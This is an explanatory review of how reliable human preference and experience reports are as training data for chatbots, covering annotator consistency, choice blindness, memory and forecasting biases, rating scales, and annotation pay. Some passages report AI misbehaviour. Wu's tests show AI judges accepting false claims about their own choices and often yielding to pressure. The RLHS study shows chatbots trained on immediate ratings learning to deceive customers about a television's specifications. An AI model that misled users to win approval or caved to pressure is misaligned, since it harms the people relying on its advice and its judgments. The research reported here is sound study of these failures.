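Asking annotators to repeat a comparison can make their reports look less or more reliable than they are. A joke about a goldfish's memory is less funny the second time, so an annotator who first preferred it to a rhymed poem might honestly switch to the poem. An annotator who remembers their first answer might repeat it just to seem consistent.

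Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 annotations. But this method identifies only the annotators whose answers vary most, and it doesn't distinguish having no opinion from having an unstable one.

### How often people agree with themselves and with one another

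In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people reported their own preferences between pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

When people compared the same answers again, they preferred the same one 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so some of these people had lost a slight preference without reversing it. With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance, but the researchers thought it was reason enough to drop the slight ones before training their model. The model then predicted other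 people's strong preferences with 73% accuracy. That is close to the 74% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the model did not have to allow for ties.

Careless annotators can't be the whole explanation for such instability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were, rather than how much they liked them, and their ratings stayed highly stable after a substantial delay with the order reversed. The contrast is only suggestive, though, because the annotators and texts were different from those in the ChatGPT experiment.

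Developers more often report how well annotators agree with one another, which is cheaper to measure. Several available figures come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's annotators about 63% of the time, and that online workers who saw some of the same pairs agreed with the recorded choices even less often. Dsouza and Kovatchev also drew their pairs from this dataset. For *TaP* (2025), three PhD students, all native Chinese speakers interested in computer science, compared answers independently.

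| Annotators | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's annotators | One another | 73% |
| Anthropic's researchers | HH-RLHF annotators | About 63% |
| Wu's online workers | Recorded HH-RLHF choices | 56% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev's students | One another | 59%, or 81% if a tie is compatible with either choice |
| *TaP*'s PhD students | One another | Nearly 80% |

These figures are hard to rank, because the tasks differ and a tie option makes exact agreement less likely. High agreement may also reflect how alike the annotators are. The three PhD students had similar backgrounds, and the AI annotators in the same project agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that AI models agreed with one another more than people did, which they suspect may indicate bias and a lack of diversity. If the aim is to learn what a varied population wants,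 near-perfect agreement could mean that the annotators are too alike to represent it.

Low agreement is equally ambiguous, since two people can disagree about a poem without either being unreliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev found evidence that the task itself causes much of the disagreement. Most of the pairs that sharply divided students in one format did not do so in the other. After removing the pairs with the largest disagreements, they found agreement high enough to call the remaining data high quality. But removing those pairs was bound to raise agreement, so this is weak evidence that the remaining answers were reliable.

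### Conflicting ratings in existing datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two datasets where the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created PluriHarms by having 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 chatbot requests was, from 0 to 100. These ratings are partly judgments about danger, so they reflect preference less purely than a choice between poems does. Li and colleagues deliberately favored borderline requests, where they expected people to disagree.

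In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They then kept only the cases where the prompt, reply and model were identical, which left 44. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. One person scored a chatbot's friendly greeting and offer of help, given in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

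The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand:

- They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting.
- They classified 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. For example, one person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. The researchers reasoned that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.
- They put 4 (9%) down to confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's question.
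- They classified one as a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted and left out every repeat where the scores were close, so the 57% does not mean that most annotations are non-attitudes. Their categories also depend on what they thought a person could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them.

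Some of these conflicts may have another explanation. PRISM participants scored each reply alongside competing replies, and the researchers did not ensure that the competing replies were the same each time. Someone might give a plain greeting 100 next to a garbled one and 50 next to a warmer one. Such scores would vary with the competing replies rather than randomly.

PluriHarms tested whether wording affected the ratings. It found only seven pairs of requests similar enough to use, and judged three of these to be the same request in different words. An annotator had rated both versions in 281 cases. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other.

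The share of annotators who rated the two versions more than 30 points apart varied widely across the three pairs. It was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for the reactor requests. One researcher judged the versions to be equivalent, which is debatable. One of the app questions specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps, so some of the annotators who rated them differently may have been reading carefully.

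The averages matter more for training than the most extreme individual cases. The app questions averaged 48 and 49, so people's inconsistencies mostly canceled out, and a larger group of annotators would give a dependable average. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65. A larger group would measure that 15-point gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it, because the wording moved many people in the same direction. Annotators' state of mind could conceivably have a similar effect, for instance if a day of reading disturbing material made them all more cautious, but no data from preference collection supports this hypothesis yet.

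Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how much inconsistent annotators affect the overall verdict. They gave each annotator an inconsistency score based on how much their ratings varied within a theme such as privacy. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. They report that for 18.6% of requests, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

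The paper's appendix supports a lower figure. In simulated panels of five annotators, using only the consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. A separate simulation using only the inconsistent annotators flipped 11 verdicts. The published number may come from adding the two, which gives 28, or 18.7%. Borderline requests flip more easily than clear ones, so the share would probably be smaller in a dataset with a smaller proportion of them.

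When filtering out inconsistent annotators flips a verdict, the new verdict is not necessarily more accurate. The consistent annotators were stricter, but consistency can be misleading. Requests about privacy range from harmless to serious, so a person who rates them all at 90 may look more consistent than one who tells them apart. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether this filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not avoid the problem by selecting annotators on those traits.

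### Swapping people's choices

Other research tests whether people notice when someone changes their answer. In an experiment that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness, and later found it in a supermarket when people chose between jams by taste and teas by smell.

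Wu adapted the experiment to chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs. After half of the choices, workers saw a new page with one answer labeled as their choice and were asked to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Workers pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers pointed out none.

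One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A worker chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer is itself a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

This result is weaker evidence against preference data than it may seem, because the swap came after the choice. Missing the swap doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary, and an ordinary dataset would have recorded the choice correctly. Workers also had little help in spotting the swap, since the page did not label the answer A or B or display the alternative. Some may have trusted the page over their own memory. Nine of the workers who challenged nothing described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

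The workers' explanations suggest that many retained some trace of their original choice. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation fit the answer the worker originally picked, even though the other one was on the screen. In 21% it fit the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. AI models did most of this sorting and people checked the results, so the exact percentages depend partly on how the models classified short comments.

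Choice blindness casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their choices. If a person can sincerely defend an answer they rejected a moment ago, their stated reason may have had little to do with the original choice. That is a problem for the proposal to align AI with people's reasons instead of their rankings. Asking for the reason before the choice might help by giving the person a standard to apply, but it could also change what they choose.

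*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people's choices were stable by offering them twice. Forty participants, mostly students, chose between pairs of faces, then chose between the same pairs again later in the session. After three of the first-round choices, each person was given the face they had not chosen. Participants failed to notice most of these swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. Yet for comparable pairs that had not been swapped, they made the same choice 93% of the time. People can evidently have a steady preference and still not notice when they are given the wrong face. Both rounds took place in one session, however, so memory may have made the choices look steadier than they would have been a week later.

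The swaps also changed what people chose next. After a swap, participants returned to their original choice only 57% of the time. When they had not noticed the swap, they did so 44% of the time, so most of these choices went to the face they had first rejected. When participants later rated every face separately, rejected faces still scored higher if a swap had presented them as the participant's choice, averaging 5.2 out of 10 compared with 4.6 otherwise.

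Earlier psychologists had claimed that choosing something makes people like it more. But in their experiments, later ratings can move towards the chosen item even if the preference never changed, because the choice reveals a preference that the earlier rating may have measured badly. Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the swaps at random. The fall from 93% to 57% is therefore good evidence that a false belief about one's own choice can create a preference. The 44% is harder to interpret, since people with weak preferences may have been both less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway. An interface that misreported users' earlier choices could presumably change their preferences in the same way.

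### AI judges and mislabeled data

Replacing the annotators with AI would not automatically solve the problem. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between answers in 200 pairs, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. With the model's original explanation still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the false claim much more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. These models had apparently been checking the claim against their written explanation rather than the two answers.

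Wu also pressured the models openly. The prompt correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median model gave in 91% of the time. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current models, which are far more capable than those tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the experiment does show that resisting a false claim about one's choice and resisting pressure to change it are separate abilities, so a developer would need to test both.

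In a third experiment, Wu tested how much damage bad labels do by reversing the recorded choice in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the roughly 161,000 training pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the other with 2 billion. Wu then measured the average gap between each model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in pairs it hadn't trained on.

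Wu estimates that the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers halves when 16% of the labels are wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. But developers usually check accuracy, which is how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. Random reversals bring the two scores closer together but usually don't change which is higher. If people choose A over B 73 times in 100, randomly reversing 30% of the records still leaves A ahead by about 59 to 41.

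Errors concentrated in close comparisons did far more harm. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact. This matters because people seem least consistent about slight preferences. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, and an annotator with a slight preference would get many of them right, so errors in real data should do less harm than this test implies.

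Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random. The damaged model's own score for its pick still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching that score would have seen steady improvement.

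None of these experiments measures how many labels are wrong in practice. Workers missed 91% of swaps, but that is not the error rate, because ordinary annotation involves no swaps. Wu takes the workers' 56% agreement with the recorded choices as a sign that many labels are unstable, but some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste. Repeating questions comes closer to measuring the error rate, but the 68% figure comes from ten people over three days, which is too little data to establish it.

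### Why the reports may still be good enough

People have some stable preferences. Someone who says they hate licorice will usually say so again next month, however the question is worded, and will leave it on the plate. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a preference genuine when it is stable over time, doesn't depend on the wording of the question, and matches the person's behavior. They accept that many comparisons between chatbot answers meet this standard. They want developers to check for it, but they don't argue for abandoning RLHF.

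Preference reports can also change over time without being unreliable. Someone who wants pistachio ice cream on Tuesday and chocolate on Friday has not made a mistake on either day. If people often answer a question about what they want by making up their minds, as Moran argued, a preference formed in response to the question can still be their own. Whether the preference will last matters if a chatbot will use the answer for years, but not if a waiter is taking an order.

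The strongest practical argument is that RLHF has worked with imperfect data. InstructGPT's annotators often disagreed, yet people preferred its answers to those of a much larger model. Wu's third experiment helps explain why, since it shows that a reward model can rank most answers correctly even when many of its labels are wrong. If the errors are random, a developer can make up for them with more data.

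InstructGPT's success is limited evidence that preference reports are reliable. The people who evaluated it also compared answers, so if they shared a bias with the annotators who trained it, such as a liking for confident prose, answers that appealed to that bias would have counted as an improvement. Much of the improvement also probably came from comparisons where the better answer was easy to see, such as when only one followed the user's instructions.

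Comparisons with an obvious winner are also the easiest for developers to automate. If AI takes over judgments of quality, a larger share of the remaining human reports will concern close calls about taste, where people are probably least consistent. The average report could therefore become less reliable even if people are no more careless than before. Asking people about their own needs instead of a stranger's should help in principle, but the participants who repeated only 68% of their choices were already comparing answers to their own questions.

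## How reliable reports of experience are

People can change their preferences without having been wrong about them. A changed report of an experience is more likely to involve a mistake, because it describes a state that existed before anyone asked about it. If a patient calls a headache unbearable on Monday and says on Thursday that Monday's headache was mild, at least one of the reports is mistaken.

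Nobody else can directly check a person's description of their experience. A doctor can watch a patient's face or take their pulse, but doctors treat these as signs of pain largely because they tend to accompany patients' reports of pain. Anyone can read a chatbot's reply to a student who failed an exam and judge whether it was condescending, but only the student can say whether it hurt. Researchers therefore test these reports indirectly, by comparing them with conditions the researchers controlled or with other reports from the same person.

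### Explaining a choice

People are often wrong about what caused their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

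Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their choices and instead name one that sounds plausible. In another of their experiments, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. Both experiments fit the explanation, since noise is a plausible reason to rate a film lower and being at the right-hand end of a row isn't a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

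These experiments can't show how common such errors are, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that the stocking experiment tested the wrong thing. The experimenters asked about the psychological causes of a decision, while introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding. A shopper might know that they compared the four pairs and settled on the last one without knowing why it looked better.

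More recent evidence suggests that people know a good deal about how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.57 when people chose between films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

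About half the participants in the home studies had an easier task because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations averaged only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so participants apparently knew something about their choices that observers couldn't infer from the choices alone. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes into a decision. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with 17% by chance.

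The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues' participants were shown the nine attributes and told to notice how they were choosing, while the shoppers had no reason to think about position. An annotator could probably say whether accuracy or tone mattered more to them, but not that they tend to favor the answer on the right. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) count choice blindness as further evidence that people's explanations can fail to match their choices.

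None of these experiments showed people misreporting a feeling. A shopper who gives a bad explanation for liking the right-hand stockings may still like them. If the student says a reply made them feel worse because it was too long, developers have better grounds for believing the reported feeling than the explanation.

### Remembering an experience

Memory distorts people's reports of how an experience felt. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the students had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it involved more discomfort.

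Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge a past episode roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last. The students had used a dial to report their discomfort as it happened, on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and during the extra half-minute it fell to about 5.7. If the 60-second mark was the worst point, the calculation is:

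Short trial: (8.4 + 8.4) / 2 = 8.4

Long trial: (8.3 + 5.7) / 2 = 7.0

The long trial therefore leaves a better memory, even though it involves more total discomfort. The explanation also accounts for the students who did not show the effect. Eleven students felt little or no relief as the water warmed, and six of them chose the short trial while five chose the long one. Of the 21 who did feel relief, 17 chose the long trial.

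Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students were willing to accept extra pain for a nicer memory. Most students said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and the researchers don't believe that anyone would have kept their hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. The students gave the long trial's length little weight, and forgetting it was not the main reason, since 17 of the 32 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer.

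Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same method on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, so that the procedure ended less painfully. Patients rated their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. Pain over the final minutes averaged 1.7 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards, the extended group rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, and the other group rated theirs at 4.9.

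The effect is real but fairly small, and patients' memories still preserved quite a lot. Their later ratings correlated at 0.56 with their average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with the worst moment, 0.33 with the final minutes, and only 0.10 with the procedure's length. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), likewise found that the peak and end of an experience affect later evaluations much more reliably than its duration does. Remembered reports are thus a reasonable guide to how intense an experience was, but a poor guide to how long it lasted.

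If people rate chatbot conversations the way they rate colonoscopies, giving little weight to how long they lasted, a user who struggles for 40 minutes before getting the right answer may rate the conversation about as highly as one who struggled for five. A developer who trained on those ratings would have little incentive to help users get the answer sooner.

### Predicting a feeling

Annotators often judge advice that nobody has followed yet. An annotator comparing two replies about whether to leave a job, for example, is partly predicting how it would feel to have left.

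Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, tested how well people predict their own feelings in six studies. In one, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after a university granted or refused them tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness reported by people who had already had the decision. Those still waiting expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years, but people who had been refused were not reliably less happy than those who had got tenure. Other studies covered the end of a romantic relationship, an election defeat and rejection by an employer. In all six, people overestimated how long their feelings would last. Gilbert and colleagues attribute this to people overlooking how good they are at consoling themselves.

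The tenure study compared one group's predictions with another group's reports, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The election study avoided this problem by asking the same voters before and after the result.

Psychologists still disagree about how far the error extends. In 2012 Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer argued that people may overestimate how long a feeling will last but are much better at predicting how strong it will be at first. They attributed part of the apparent error to people misinterpreting the question. Someone asked how happy they will be in general after an election may instead answer how they will feel about the election. Predictions of intensity are more accurate when researchers ask about feelings towards the event itself.

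Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis had left out contrary studies and miscoded others. Levine, Lench and colleagues, in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that the pattern was the same after they made the changes their critics wanted. Both sides accept that people can overestimate how long a feeling will last. An annotator who can predict how upsetting a blunt reply would be to read may therefore still misjudge how someone would feel six months after taking its advice.

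### Putting a feeling on a scale

Even people who know exactly how they feel have to turn the feeling into a number, and they do this differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured the differences with calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, such as how dark a gray circle is. If one person rates a circle 60 and another rates the same circle 75, they are probably using the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences among about 3,350 online workers, and these were correlated with demographic traits. A gap in reported happiness between two groups could therefore partly reflect how each group uses the scale.

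Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's habits with a "shifter", which captures where they center their answers, and a "stretcher", which captures how widely they spread them. A simplified version is:

reported score = a + b × feeling

Suppose one person has a = 0 and b = 1, and another has a = 3 and b = 0.5. When both have a feeling of strength 4, the first reports 4 and the second reports 5. If the feeling rises to 6 for both, they both report 6. They have felt the same thing throughout, but the first seems to have improved twice as much as the second.

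However, both people report an improvement. As long as b is positive and each person's habits stay the same, their scale doesn't affect which of two replies they say made them feel worse. This gives the comparisons used in RLHF an advantage over ratings from 0 to 100, though a comparison can't show whether both replies were bad.

The formula also assumes that a person's steps are even, so that moving from 3 to 4 is the same change in feeling as moving from 7 to 8. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that comparing scores between people requires both even steps and a shared meaning for each point. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tested how much uneven steps matter by recalculating more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers on wellbeing. Its experiments suggested that people's steps are only mildly uneven. Allowing for this rarely changed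 whether something appeared to raise or lower wellbeing, but it made estimates of how large one effect is relative to another unreliable. By analogy, a developer could learn from ratings that both flattery and lecturing make users feel worse, but should be wary of concluding that lecturing is three times as bad.

### Mistakes about present feelings

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *The Unreliability of Naïve Introspection* (2008) that people are often wrong about what they are experiencing right now, even when they are calm and paying attention. For example, many people have apparently been wrong all their lives in believing that they see a wide area in front of them clearly. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they can't tell its suit until it is surprisingly close to the center of their view.

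His other examples include emotions and thoughts. A person can sincerely deny being angry while their spouse, who can see their face, correctly insists that they are. People also disagree about whether a thought has a feel of its own, apart from any images or inner speech that accompany it, and examining their own thinking has not settled the disagreement.

There are several replies:

- The card may show only that people overestimate what they can identify at the edge of their vision, which is a mistake about their abilities rather than about how things look to them.
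- People who describe their inner lives differently may have different inner lives. Some report vivid mental images and others report none, and both may be right.
- Schwitzgebel chose hard questions. He allowed that people may be dependable about severe pain or a bright color straight ahead, though he thought that defenders of introspection had generalized from these easy cases.
- Better methods may produce better reports. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, even if they are poor at explaining it afterwards.

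In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990), Russell Hurlburt treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarized the subject had become. In his own method, people carried a beeper that went off at random and noted what was in their experience just before the beep. An interviewer later helped them separate that experience from their theories about themselves. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tested the method on one volunteer and published the interviews in a 2007 book. Hurlburt thought the volunteer's reports were largely believable, but Schwitzgebel remained doubtful.

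Developers would mostly need simple reports, such as whether a reply was upsetting, and these are closer to reports of pain than to claims about what thinking feels like. But the example of the angry spouse is a reason not to trust such reports too much, since developers would be asking about emotions. It also suggests that other people can sometimes correct a report of experience, if only by prompting the person to look again.

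### Asking in the moment

Experience sampling reduces the role of memory by asking people how they feel during their day. Typically, a phone prompts them at several random times a day, for a week or more, to answer a few short questions about their feelings and what they are doing. Averaging the answers weights long stretches of boredom by how long they lasted, which a single question at the end of the week would probably not do.

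The method requires a lot of cooperation, since six prompts a day for a week means 42 interruptions. People who are driving, asleep or arguing tend not to respond, so the missing moments may differ from the recorded ones. Repeated questions about a mood may also change it, and a prompt during a conversation with a chatbot becomes part of the experience it is meant to measure.

A diary is less intrusive. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and say how they felt during each. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women this way twice, two weeks apart. They calculated each woman's net affect, her positive feelings minus her negative ones, with longer episodes counting for more. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.64 for net affect and 0.59 for overall satisfaction with life.

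Both figures reflect real change as well as error. The diary covered a different day each time, so some of the change in net affect must have been real. Most people's lives change little in two weeks, so the changes in life satisfaction are more likely to have been mainly noise. Noise of that size makes correlations look weaker than they are. If life satisfaction had a true correlation of 0.5 with something that researchers could measure perfectly, a reliability of 0.59 would reduce the observed correlation to 0.38, because the true correlation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability.

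If people's errors are independent, averaging 100 answers cuts the typical error to a tenth of that in a single answer. Krueger and Schkade concluded that these measures are less reliable than data on income or education but probably good enough for much research, especially comparisons between groups. By the same reasoning, experience reports are better suited to finding out which of two chatbots leaves people feeling better on average than to tailoring a chatbot to one person based on a single answer.

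### What the numbers predict

Reports can be consistent and still be wrong, so researchers also look for links between what people say about their feelings and what they do later. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. People who gave low ratings to their job, relationship or neighborhood were more likely to leave it afterwards, and people who rated their health low were more likely to end up in the hospital.

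Each point lower on the scale went with a roughly equal rise in the chance of leaving. People who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*. Kaiser and Oswald found that a single numerical rating of a person's feelings predicted behavior better than a collection of social and economic facts about that person. Kaiser told Oxford Sparks in *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour* that they don't know whether the result would hold in poorer countries.

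The link between people's job ratings and their later resignations is strong evidence that the ratings are informative, since random ratings would not predict who quits. It is weaker evidence about what the ratings measure. A person who has already decided to quit might give the job a low rating for that reason, regardless of how they feel on an ordinary day. The straight-line relationship between ratings and quitting also doesn't prove that each step on the scale represents an equal change in feeling. The chance of quitting might rise unevenly with unhappiness, and uneven steps on the scale could cancel this out.

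### Waiting for the consequences

Someone can be pleased with a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation and disappointed with it a week later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of collecting ratings before or after people learn the consequences of the advice. In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer who needs an 8K television. The chatbot can see each television's specifications, but the customer has to ask for them.

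A customer who rates the conversation straight away has to rely on what they now believe about the television. Write U(s) for how good the purchase is if the facts are s, b(s) for the probability the customer assigns to those facts after the conversation, and P(s) for the probability given by a model of the world that hasn't seen the chatbot's claims. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are:

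Immediate rating: Σ b(s) U(s)

Hindsight rating: Σ P(s) U(s)

Suppose a television is worth +1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot that persuades the customer it is 95% likely to have 8K earns an immediate rating of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the television lacks 8K, the hindsight rating is −1. Training on immediate ratings can therefore reward the chatbot for changing the customer's beliefs through false claims. Training on hindsight ratings removes that reward, because the chatbot's claims don't change the television's resolution.

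Liang and colleagues trained small language models with immediate ratings and with hindsight ratings, using a larger model to play the customer. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A purchase that met the requirement scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. With immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their purchase scores fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose.

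The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, rated the service, learned whether any item they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Ratings used in training | First rating (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Value of the decision | Regret |
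|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

One of the chatbots was misleading its customers, but the two were equally popular in the first ratings. A developer who collected only those ratings could not have told which chatbot was better.

The experiment clearly shows that timing matters, but it concerns experience only indirectly. The researchers assigned the requirements, and the participants never took a television home. Their second rating mostly reflected whether the item had 8K resolution, which a program could have checked. Reports of experience would be harder to replace when the consequence is a feeling, such as loneliness after moving to a new city for work.

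Waiting to ask people about a chatbot's advice can have drawbacks as well as benefits. Six months after moving on a chatbot's advice, a person knows how the move turned out, but a new friend or a bad landlord may have affected their mood more than the chatbot did. They may also remember mainly the worst week and the most recent one. Asking both at the time of the advice and six months later would at least record how the advice felt before later events influenced that feeling.

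Liang and colleagues avoid the delay by simulating the consequences and showing them to the person or AI model giving the rating. They argue that the simulation need not be perfectly accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said and so don't reward the chatbot for misleading people. This works well for televisions, but a person who reads that they moved to a new city and know nobody there still has to guess how that would feel.

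## What reports cost and what could reduce the supply

Most of the large sums in the news about human data pay for expertise, such as a lawyer's check of a chatbot's reading of a contract. They are a poor guide to what it would cost to keep collecting preference reports, because those don't require expertise. If a developer asks the same lawyer which of two poems they prefer, almost anyone else could give an equally good answer.

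### Expert pay and ordinary pay

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Advertised rates vary widely, even within one profession. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects listings from job boards, the median advertised rate on December 4 for legal, medical and financial roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

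Few contractors appear to earn the advertised rates full time. The recruiting company Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, the median advertised rate for math and science roles.

Investors expect the demand for expertise to last. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody argues that models lack two kinds of professional knowledge, how to do a task and how a particular company wants it done. The second kind partly reflects the company's preferences, but Mercor's experts mostly supply quality judgments. Foody also has a commercial interest in predicting that customers will keep needing those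 experts.

Work that requires no special qualification pays much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 people doing data work in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay for that time. At the median wage and hours, someone who also waits three unpaid hours a week earns about $13.60 per hour at the computer. Academic researchers pay similar rates for survey answers, typically between $12 and $15 an hour.

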